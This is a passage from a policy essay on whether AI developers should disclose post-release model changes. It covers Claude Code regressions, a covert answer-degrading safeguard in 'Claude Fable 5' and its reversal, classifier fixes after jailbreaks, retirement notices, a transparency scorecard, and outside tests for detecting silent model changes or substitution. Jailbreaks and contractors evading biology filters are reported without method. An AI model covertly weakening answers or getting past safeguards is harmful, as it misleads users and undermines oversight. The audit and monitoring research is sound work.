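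Most of this is internal quality control and might well have caught the length limit, which the broader evaluations did eventually expose. Anthropic also set up an X account, @ClaudeDevs, to explain its product decisions and said it would post the same updates on GitHub, but it did not promise to announce every change to the system prompt. Its new tools for reviewing and auditing those changes appear to be for its own engineers.

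Gradual release limits the number of people a bad change can hurt, but it also makes faults harder to trace from outside, because two colleagues may have different versions of the tool in the same week. This was part of what made the spring's problems so confusing. Users would need to know when a release began and ended, not just a single changelog date, and ideally whether it had reached them yet.

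The effort setting caused another dispute in August 2026, when users objected to an unannounced experiment with its scale and Anthropic replied that performance was unaffected.

### What a duty to disclose would have caught

A rule limited to changes in a model's weights would have covered none of the three changes. The Claude Code case is not unusual. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* observed that when users think a model has got worse, the cause is often the tools or infrastructure around it, and that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure had led to similar complaints before.

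A broader duty to disclose known changes would have covered the lower effort, the caching change and the length limit, but not the bug, because Anthropic didn't know about it. In an honest entry for 26 March, Anthropic would have written that Claude Code now cleared old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. That was the plan, but because of the bug the software didn't work that way.

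The list could still have helped. Someone who noticed Claude becoming forgetful in the last days of March could have seen that a change to its memory of its own reasoning was dated 26 March. They could then have checked whether the trouble started after long breaks and went away in a new session, which takes an hour or two and no access to Anthropic's code. Instead, users spent weeks arguing about effort levels and computing power. Nolan reported that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude "extremely sloppy" over two weeks. The caching bug may have been the reason, though his post alone can't establish that. Anthropic later said that people who sent in feedback or posted examples it could reproduce had made the fixes possible, and better information would presumably have produced better examples.

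InfoQ reported that a Reddit user had found instructions to be brief still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had reverted the length limit. The user quoted the phrase "short and concise", not the limits of 25 and 100 words, so Anthropic may have removed the line it described and left another with a similar effect. Users could have checked this if Anthropic had published the old and new text.

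Advance notice would have done little harm, since none of the three changes was an urgent safety fix. The length limit had been in testing for weeks, and the frozen screens were an annoyance that users could avoid by lowering the effort themselves. Undoing the changes was more urgent. Anthropic removed the length limit as soon as it saw the 3% drop, so a rule with a waiting period would need to let developers reverse a recent change immediately and log the reversal the same day.

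## The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 and the case for quiet safety fixes

A company that changes a safeguard has a better argument for not disclosing it than Anthropic had with Claude Code, because the notice may reach the people the safeguard is meant to stop. Anthropic made a version of that argument in June 2026, after it released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction users could not see.

### A restriction users could not see

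Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. Safety classifiers screened requests to Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on launch day that if the classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passed it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The system also passed on requests that were flagged as suspected distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page safety document, the company's apps notified users which model had handled their request.

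A fourth safeguard dealt with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. Anthropic wrote in the original system card that it would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes it at length. The company listed three possible methods: modifying the prompt, using steering vectors (which push the model's internal computation in a chosen direction), and fine-tuning a small set of weights. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The restriction could still have covered much of the work of a company whose business is training models.

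Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about speeding up AI development, especially about helping other developers build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned the use of Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban technically would avoid helping the companies most willing to break it. The restriction also suited Anthropic commercially. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, that the motive might be partly safety and partly competition, and he thought the restriction legitimate either way. In one heading of the system card, Anthropic calls the measures "competitive use safeguards".

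Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard only when it abandoned the secrecy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the company's statement. People can probe a visible safeguard, because every refusal gives them some idea of where the limit is. It therefore has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

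The reasoning is plausible, but outsiders could not have checked the claim about false positives. When a visible filter blocks a harmless question, the user can complain. But a researcher who got a wrongly weakened answer from Fable 5 would probably have blamed the model or her own prompt, so Anthropic would not have heard about the mistake.

### The objections and the reversal

Researchers found the paragraph within hours of the launch, and many objected to the secrecy more than to the limit. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, summed up the complaint as the view that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted that the visible filters were within Anthropic's power to impose, though they could be frustrating.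 He called the hidden one "appalling". Users also worried that they had paid for answers the company had deliberately made worse, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the suspicion that AI companies talk about safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Disclosure does not satisfy these critics, since a company can announce a restriction and still keep it.

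Anthropic gave up the secrecy within about two days. It apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", the phrase it had used in April about Claude Code's reasoning effort. It would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and tell users each time, and API customers would get a refusal with a reason. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers, but gave no figure, so the size of the drawback to making this safeguard visible is unknown.

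Fable 5 had the hidden safeguard from the day it was released, so a law that covered only changes after release would not have applied to it. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in a long document, but not in the conversations it affected. Engadget wrongly reported that the documentation did not mention it.

Anthropic announced the reversal on X, in statements to the press and in the system card's changelog, but the exact date of the change is unclear. On X, Anthropic said the new behaviour would begin "starting this week", with one part of the API version to follow in a few days. But in a changelog entry dated 11 June, it wrote that it had already updated the safeguards. The next day it took both models offline for a different reason. Anyone who used Fable 5 for AI research that week would need to know exactly when the behaviour changed to tell which answers to distrust.

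### Which model answered

Professional testers had trouble even with the visible safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done a task. Through the API, they got a refusal by default and had to choose between counting it as a failure and sending the question to Opus 4.8.

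How refusals were scored mattered a great deal in some subjects. Vals AI, a testing company, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 got 93% and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but got 56% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures. Artificial Analysis, another tester, found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index and published a blended score. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks and sometimes switched the model partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 was used.

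These testers could at least separate the results, because Anthropic had left them a record. With the hidden safeguard, there was no switch to record, because Fable 5 itself gave the weakened answer. A tester measuring the model's skill at AI research might have believed and published a misleadingly low score. Hiding this ability is awkward because one of the risks Anthropic assesses in the same system card is how much AI can speed up its own development.

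The Batch's article also points out that Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, so any score that includes them may soon be out of date. With a dated log of classifier changes, testers would know which results to rerun.

### How often and how fast safeguards change

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that it had changed its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons "repeatedly" since its previous safeguards report, in May 2025. It wanted to make them more robust and cheaper to run. An early version increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters of this kind. Anthropic did not say how many changes it made or when, although in the same list it gave the exact date of a change in how it grants exemptions.

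Before a significant change, Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty, paying outsiders to look for weaknesses. Its bounty programme and outside testers had found several jailbreaks, or ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic admitted that these "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", though it had fixed all but the most recent.

Some fixes are much faster. A new line in a system prompt can go live the same night, as OpenAI's did in April 2025. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview without its blocking filters for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The flaw had already been open for several weeks. The 133 million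 chats in the headline were a separate problem. Anthropic had not thought of the platforms where contractors rate its models as a risk, so it could not have given notice of the gap before learning of it. It later raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

Retraining a classifier takes weeks. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By 30 June it had trained a new classifier, which it described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests in ordinary coding.

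The biology filter took longer to change. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and loosened the filter on 7 August. Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules, consulting experts and retraining it. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

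All these examples except the system prompt come from one company, and the June fix was unusual because the model was offline and the government was involved. Still, the examples suggest that a single deadline would work poorly for safeguards, because some fixes take an evening and others take a month.

### Four arguments against notice

Critics of disclosure can argue that notice would delay safety fixes, inform people who want to misuse a model, push developers towards broader filters, and give companies a reason to postpone or bundle fixes. The strength of each argument depends on when the notice is due.

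| Timing | Delay | Information for misuse | Broader filters | Postponed or bundled fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | As long as the review takes | Little, if the regulator keeps the request confidential | Little, for the same reason | Strong incentive |
| Prior notice | The whole notice period | Most, because the weakness is still open | Some pressure | Strong incentive |
| Simultaneous notice | The time it takes to write | Some | Some pressure | Weak if the notice is short |
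| Later notice | None | Less, if the fix has held | Little pressure | Weakest |

#### Delay

People can find weaknesses in a model in much less time than most notice periods last. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request. No counterargument justifies requiring developers to give notice or get approval before making urgent fixes to gaps like that. Even the US Food and Drug Administration generally lets makers of medical devices install routine security patches without asking first.

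Disclosing a safety fix after it is made avoids delaying it, but until then there is no explanation for customers like Jack Darcy, whose app broke when Gemini began refusing its material. A deadline of a day or two after the fix would serve them reasonably well.

The argument is also weaker for changes that take weeks to prepare. Anthropic had plenty of time to write a page about its new biology filter. That change loosened a safeguard, so announcing it a week early would have put nobody in danger. An exception for urgent fixes should depend on whether the change stops a harm, not just on whether it involves a safety classifier.

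#### Information for people trying to misuse the model

Announcing that a weakness has been fixed reveals that it existed. Readers might look for parts of it the company missed, or try to exploit the same weakness in a competitor's model. Prior notice would be worst, because it would reveal the weakness before it was fixed.

A developer can reduce the risk by naming the component and the date but not the method. Software companies similarly withhold the details of a flaw until customers can install the patch. Anthropic disclosed more than this minimum in its posts of 30 June and 7 August. In each, it named the classifier, reported a measured effect and described the remaining drawbacks for users, but explained the method only in outline. The June post is not a hard test of this approach, however, because the government's order had already made the weakness widely known. Disclosing the date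 and component would reveal more about a previously unknown flaw, especially if the fix was only partial.

A company also can't hide a change very well by staying silent. Someone whose harmful requests worked on Monday and fail on Tuesday can guess that the company changed something, while an honest customer whose harmless requests start failing the same day has more trouble working out why. A notice would mostly inform people who had not been testing the safeguard, and they would learn little from the date of the change.

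#### Broader and clumsier filters

Anthropic's defence of its hidden safeguard concerned whether to tell users each time the safeguard acted. Someone probing a filter can learn from every such message. By contrast, a company can disclose once that it has changed a model, without revealing how the filter treats any particular request. So even a reader who finds Anthropic's argument convincing can support a public log of changes.

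A weaker form of the argument does apply to change notices. A company that has to announce a narrow fix might widen it first, fearing that publicity will draw people to nearby gaps. Anthropic's June classifier did flag more harmless requests, but publicity may have played no part in that. The company was also trying to satisfy the government, and it had deliberately built a wide safety margin into Fable 5's filters from the start. In August it announced a narrower biology filter, so publicity does not always lead to broader filters.

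The biology filter does show that a broad, visible safeguard can harm ordinary users. For weeks, people with routine questions about lab results or symptoms got a weaker model. But they knew it and could ask elsewhere. A hidden safeguard might have affected fewer people but harmed each of them more, since someone who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately poor may act on it. Comparing the two kinds of safeguard only by their number of false positives leaves out this difference in harm.

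#### Postponed and bundled fixes

If every fix requires a report, a company may hold small fixes to release together, or delay one that seems too minor to justify the paperwork. Users would then be exposed to known weaknesses for longer. Releasing fixes together would also make faults harder to trace, as OpenAI found when it combined several changes in one GPT-4o update.

This prediction about how companies behave is reasonable, but none of the cases above tests it. It is more plausible the more work disclosure requires. Anthropic already runs a bug bounty before significant classifier changes, and a two-line log entry would add very little work to that. Requiring a full safety evaluation for every adjustment would add far more. Lawmakers could also let companies bundle the notices instead of the fixes, for example in a monthly list that dates each change. Companies would still have a reason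 to delay fixes if regulators treated each entry as an admission of fault.

### Confidential notice

For some fixes, disclosing even the component and the date may reveal too much, at least for a while. In those cases, a developer could tell a regulator in confidence and publish a short entry later. CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, run a standing process for reported jailbreaks. Officials would reproduce the problem, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity and authorise public disclosure that limits the security risk. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing.

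The same dispute gives companies a reason to fix problems without telling anyone. After officials heard about the jailbreak, the public lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, although the parties disagreed about how serious it was. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale so that companies and governments can discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. An agreed scale might make officials' reactions more predictable and reporting less risky.

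Confidential notice to a regulator doesn't help a customer whose product has stopped working, so it can delay a public entry but not replace it. It would, however, let the regulator check whether a change that a company calls a safety fix really is one. Anthropic presented its limit on AI research as a safety measure, but some critics thought the company was protecting its lead. If developers alone decided which changes were too sensitive to disclose, they could keep a restriction like that hidden for as long as they liked.

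## What developers promise about changes and what outsiders can verify

Much of what customers can count on when a model changes comes from developers' own policies. These policies are far more specific about when a company will switch a model off than about how it may alter the model before then.

### Retirement notices

On its *Deprecations* page in August 2026, OpenAI promised API customers at least six months' notice before it retired a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants, such as those tuned for chat or coding. It could retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. It could also shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons, but said it would still give "as much notice as reasonably possible". By November, OpenAI had removed that promise from the page but kept the exception.

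OpenAI usually gives the six months' notice. In June 2026, for instance, it announced that GPT-5 and o3 would leave the API on 11 December. But on 14 October it gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months. Neither looks like a specialised variant, and in April an older GPT-4o snapshot had received the full six months. OpenAI gave no safety or compliance reason on the page. Someone on its community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice", and the complaint seems correct under the published terms.

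OpenAI made a vaguer promise to people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT. After the company restored the model in August 2025, Altman assured them of ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days' notice is hard to call ample for people who had already lost the model once, and it was shorter than the ninety days OpenAI gave users of o3.

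Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. According to the dates in its *Model deprecations*, it has kept this promise for every retirement announced since the start of 2025. Claude Opus 3 got over six months' notice in 2025, but the retirements announced in 2026 came with only 60 to 62 days. The promise covers the API but not every product built on it. Claude Code dropped Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 in March 2026, before Anthropic announced either model's retirement from the API. Other companies that offer Claude models on their clouds also set their own retirement dates. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon had scheduled Claude 3 Haiku to stay available for 143 days after Anthropic retired it.

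A company can also restrict a model without retiring it. In September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, to save capacity. Google stressed that it had not deprecated the models. But a researcher who had never used Gemini 2.5 can no longer check someone else's published results on it through the API.

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model also takes away the old version researchers need for comparison. The company has committed to preserving the weights of its models and hopes to make past ones available again, but it has not given a date.

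### Promises about models still in service

Developers promise stability for snapshots, but tell customers who choose an alias to expect changes. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the snapshot behind the alias `chat-latest` "will be regularly updated". According to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, an auto-updated alias always moves to the newest stable version of a Gemini model, and a table lists where each alias currently points. Both companies disclose that the model will change, but a customer who reads the policy still doesn't know how the next change will affect an application.

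Two developers have gone further by publishing their system prompts. Anthropic began publishing those of its Claude apps in 2024, and xAI began posting those of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised edit had made Grok bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on X got a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

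A published prompt is useful for following deliberate edits, and Claude Code's users asked for this in the spring of 2026. It protects less well against the kind of incident that led xAI to publish its prompts, since an employee who adds an unauthorised line has no reason to post it. Outsiders can't inspect the prompt a company is actually running, so Abraham and Bucknall did not try to score the content of system prompts.

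Governments have obtained promises too, but mostly about launches. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test new models before release and to publish reports on significant new public releases. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models throughout the life cycle, and to be open about how they did so unless that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Seoul wording could cover changes to a model after release, but neither set of commitments requires companies to tell customers about them.

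Companies still appear to honour their commitments about launches reasonably well. Of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied, seven publish numerical safety measurements, and six document substantial new safety tests when they release a major version. This is only indirect evidence, because Abraham and Bucknall did not set out to check the commitments, and some of the nine, such as DeepSeek, never signed them. There is too little public information to tell whether companies honour their commitments to assess models throughout the life cycle.

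### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall built their scorecard to measure how much of this an outsider can see. They checked the public record against 29 questions for each of nine developers that run their own APIs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They assessed seven companies that host other developers' models on four further questions.

One rater did all the scoring, using public documents, archived copies of them and ordinary API access, and recorded the evidence for every score. A co-author then checked whether that evidence justified the scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how much a second rater would have disagreed. The findings that no company met a criterion are more reliable than the rest, because the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting each one.

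The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere scored 22 out of a possible 35, because questions about consumer chatbots did not apply to it, so its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's. The ranking deserves little weight, and the counts for individual questions are more useful, because the scoring favors questions with numerical answers. A developer can earn up to three points on a numerical question, such as how much notice it gives before retiring a model, but at most one on a yes-or-no question, even one about whether an outsider can match a model to its safety evaluation. A company can therefore raise its rank by retiring models slowly.

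| What the developer does | How many do it |
|---|---|
| Keeps public release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Describes how the behaviour of particular versions has changed | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in those notes | 2 of 9 |
| Publishes a central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| States which dated snapshot its chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |
| Names, in a safety evaluation, a fixed version that customers can call | 1 of 9, in part |
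| Ties its content policy to particular model versions | 0 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider match the model being served to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The count in the second row is uncertain because Abraham and Bucknall write "four of nine" in their text but 3/9 in the bracket beside it. Either way, fewer than half the developers do it. Companies document launches and prices in detail, but they document changes in behaviour much less often. Google's announcement of the Gemini update that broke Darcy's app fits this pattern.

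The hosts' scores tell little, since six of the seven got three points out of four and Fireworks AI got two.

#### Matching GPT-5 to its safety tests

GPT-5 is among the best-documented models in the sample, so it is a good test of whether documents are enough to check a developer's claims. Suppose an auditor wants to check the safety figures OpenAI published for it. The roughly forty-page system card gives scores for several categories of harmful request and for the variants OpenAI tested, which it calls `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`.

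The auditor then finds a snapshot named `gpt-5-2025-08-07` in the API. Nothing in the system card connects this snapshot to either of the two names, so she can't tell which dated version produced the published scores. She also can't tell which content policy was in force during the tests, because OpenAI writes one policy for its whole service and does not link revisions to snapshots. If she tests the snapshot and gets a different score, she won't know whether the model has changed or whether she tested something different from what OpenAI tested. OpenAI will shut the snapshot down on 11 December 2026, after which she would need a special arrangement to use it.

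One sentence in the system card naming the snapshot would have solved her first problem. Anthropic comes closest to doing this. It reports that it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, which customers can call by name. Some of its figures for dangerous capabilities, though, are the highest that any of several internal versions reached, including versions with the safeguards removed. That is a sensible way to estimate a worst case, but these figures do not describe the model that customers use.

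Naming the snapshot would not prove that the company is serving it, because the model name in an API response is the company's own statement. No developer in the sample offers a way to confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind a response are the ones it evaluated.

#### What a score means

The scorecard measures the quality of a company's public record. A low score shows that the company publishes little, not that it tests carelessly or hides changes. Meta's API, for example, was in preview or behind a waiting list for part of the study, so its practices were harder to observe. A company could also score well with a tidy changelog that left out half its changes, because the rater could only read what the company had written. Finding such omissions requires other methods.

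### What the changelogs contain

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, examined 143 model updates that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI announced between October 2023 and January 2025, and sorted them into eight types. It reports in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that spreads through the many products built on a model. Only 4.8% were mainly about improving safety and security.

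The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it measures how often companies extend their models rather than how often they make them dangerous. The Future Society counted an update if it could raise risk through new features, greater capabilities or wider distribution, and almost any successful product update would qualify. Its examples include web search in Mistral's chatbot and the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of updates out of 143, so The Future Society presumably calculated them from a different total, which it does not give in the article.

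The updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than their initial releases. A business that tested a model only at launch would have had a poor idea of what it was using a year later, even if every change was an improvement.

The 4.8% has two possible explanations. Companies may make few safety changes, or they may make many and leave them out of their changelogs. The second explanation has some support, since only two of the nine developers in the scorecard flag safety-relevant changes, and Anthropic didn't list a series of classifier updates. A study of changelogs can't determine which explanation is right, because it misses every unannounced update.

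The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, is much broader than either study, grading companies on matters such as training data, computing resources and their models' effects on society. According to *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new questions and companies, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive. Abraham and Bucknall note that disclosure after release was one of the weakest areas in the index, which agrees with their own results. The index's average of 40 out of 100 and the scorecard's 44% measure different things, since a company could disclose everything about its training data without disclosing anything about its latest update.

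### Detecting changes from outside

An outsider who doesn't trust the changelog can test the model repeatedly and look for differences. Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of GPT versions from March and June 2023 is the best-known early attempt. Many readers misread it as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that a model's behaviour can change without any loss of ability.

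Their clearest example concerned prime numbers. The original test included only primes. The March version of GPT-4 tended to call any number prime and the June version tended to call any number composite, so the model seemed to have become very bad at recognising primes. In fact, neither version had been doing the arithmetic. The change would still have affected any product that relied on those answers, so the criticism does not weaken the case for disclosure.

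Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. Catching an unannounced change requires constant testing, which gets expensive. The DailyBench project ran a set of standard questions on five models four times a day and stopped after forty days because it cost $5 a day.

#### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin and colleagues found that token probabilities offer a much cheaper way to detect changes to a model. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These contain much more information than the text, because a small change to the weights may shift the probabilities without changing the chosen token.

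The difficulty is that the numbers wobble even when nothing has changed, partly because the servers process each request alongside other people's, and partly because successive requests may go to different chips. The test therefore has to distinguish a real shift from ordinary noise:

1. Send the API the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Repeat this several times.
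2. Do the same again later.
3. For each token, average the values from each batch. If a token is missing from one reply, use the lowest value in that reply instead.
4. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring the sign, and average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result S.
5. Mix all the replies together, divide them at random into two groups of the original size, and calculate S again. Do this many times, and count how often the shuffled S is at least as large as the real one.

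If the model has not changed, it does not matter which batch a reply came from, so the real S should be similar to the values of S computed after shuffling.

Take an invented case with four replies a day and only two tokens.

| | Log probabilities of "Hello" | Average | Log probabilities of "It" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 |
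| Tuesday | −0.70, −0.72, −0.68, −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.90, −0.88, −0.92, −0.90 | −0.90 |

As ordinary percentages, the chance of "Hello" has fallen from about 61% to 50%, and the chance of "It" has risen from about 30% to 41%. The averages differ by 0.20 and 0.30, so S is (0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.25. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two groups of four. Only two give an S as large as 0.25: the true division and the same division with the days swapped. Every other division mixes Monday and Tuesday replies, which brings the averages closer together. The p-value is the share of divisions with an S at least as large as that of the true division, which is 2/70, or about 0.03. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the tester would conclude that something had changed, even though a user who typed "x" on both days might well have seen "Hello" each time.

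To test the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning some, deleting weights from others and adding random noise to the rest. The method reliably detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915 overall, against 0.878 for a test that asked the model 100 algebra questions. The margins of error overlap, so the method may not be more accurate, but it is cheaper. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring of one endpoint, meaning one model as served by one company, would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra test.

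#### What the monitoring found

The researchers then watched 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They could not know when a real change occurred, so they used a strict test. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least twelve standard deviations above its recent average. The shift in the invented example would have been far too small to count.

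They identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. Most of the endpoints served such models, so the raw count exaggerates how much more often they changed, but a difference remains after accounting for monitoring time. The hosts of open models averaged roughly one suspected change per endpoint per year. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together averaged about one per endpoint every four years, although three changes are too few to support a firm comparison.

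The researchers detected no changes in the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored. This is modest evidence that OpenAI keeps its promise about snapshots, and it shows that outside monitoring can support a company's claims as well as undermine them. The result doesn't apply to ChatGPT, which the researchers did not monitor.

They wrote to some of the companies about the earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied a particular change, so the suspicions are well founded but unconfirmed.

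### What detection misses

Log-probability tracking can't show why a model changed, because new weights, a new system prompt, lower numerical precision and different chips can all shift the log-probabilities. It also can't show whether the change matters. At one endpoint run by the host Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, and the researchers suspected a superficial change in how the software converts text into tokens. They argue that companies should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, since even a new chip can interfere with reproducing an experiment, but this rule would suit researchers better than most customers.

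The method also misses several of the changes that caused the most trouble in 2025 and 2026. The letter "x" will not trigger a router meant for emotional conversations or a classifier meant to detect questions about biology. It also would not have exposed Claude Code's caching bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for a long time. A tester could send prompts designed to set off a particular safeguard, but would first have to guess which one had changed.

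Limited access to models also restricts what outsiders can verify. When Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies, only 23% returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began rejecting OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, though it still accepted them on its own API. There is no sign that OpenAI meant to obstruct monitoring, but the change made the cheapest version of the test impossible through OpenRouter.

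*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes from a model's text alone, without token probabilities. The method searches for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, where a model picks its most likely token, most prompts produce the same answer every time, but these borderline prompts sometimes produce one answer and sometimes another. A tiny change to the model makes one token more likely than the other, and the other answer stops appearing.

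To find such prompts, the researchers sent each candidate three times and kept those that gave more than one answer. They then checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected 8 lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. The match is good evidence that the method works, and it also shows that the company may have already announced a change that outsiders suspect.

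This method depends on the temperature setting, which some developers are removing. Anthropic removed it in the October 2026 version of its API, and its models from Claude 4.7 onwards already rejected any value but the default. Outsiders can therefore no longer run this test on those models as designed. Anthropic says the setting no longer applies to current models.

A host can also secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model and bill for the expensive one. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) presents a test meant to detect this from the text of 200 replies, for less than $0.16 in API charges. The tester runs the advertised model on her own computer and measures how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. But honest hosts choose different temperatures, add their own system prompts or discourage repetition, usually without documenting it, and all of these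 make the text look odd. The company found that even a model's own developer penalized repetition, and the developer's endpoint passed the audit only because the researchers had allowed for such penalties.

The method adjusts for oddities shared by the whole batch of replies, then counts the individual replies that still don't fit. With one reply in ten coming from a substitute, it caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. It did badly where a host would gain most from substituting a model. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary settings, the method never caught it at that rate, even with 400 replies. It also requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude, Gemini or GPT.

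Developers have their own reasons to adopt such tools. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount that in 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company found them, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. An hourly check costing cents a year might have detected the problem sooner.

### Contracts that restrict testing

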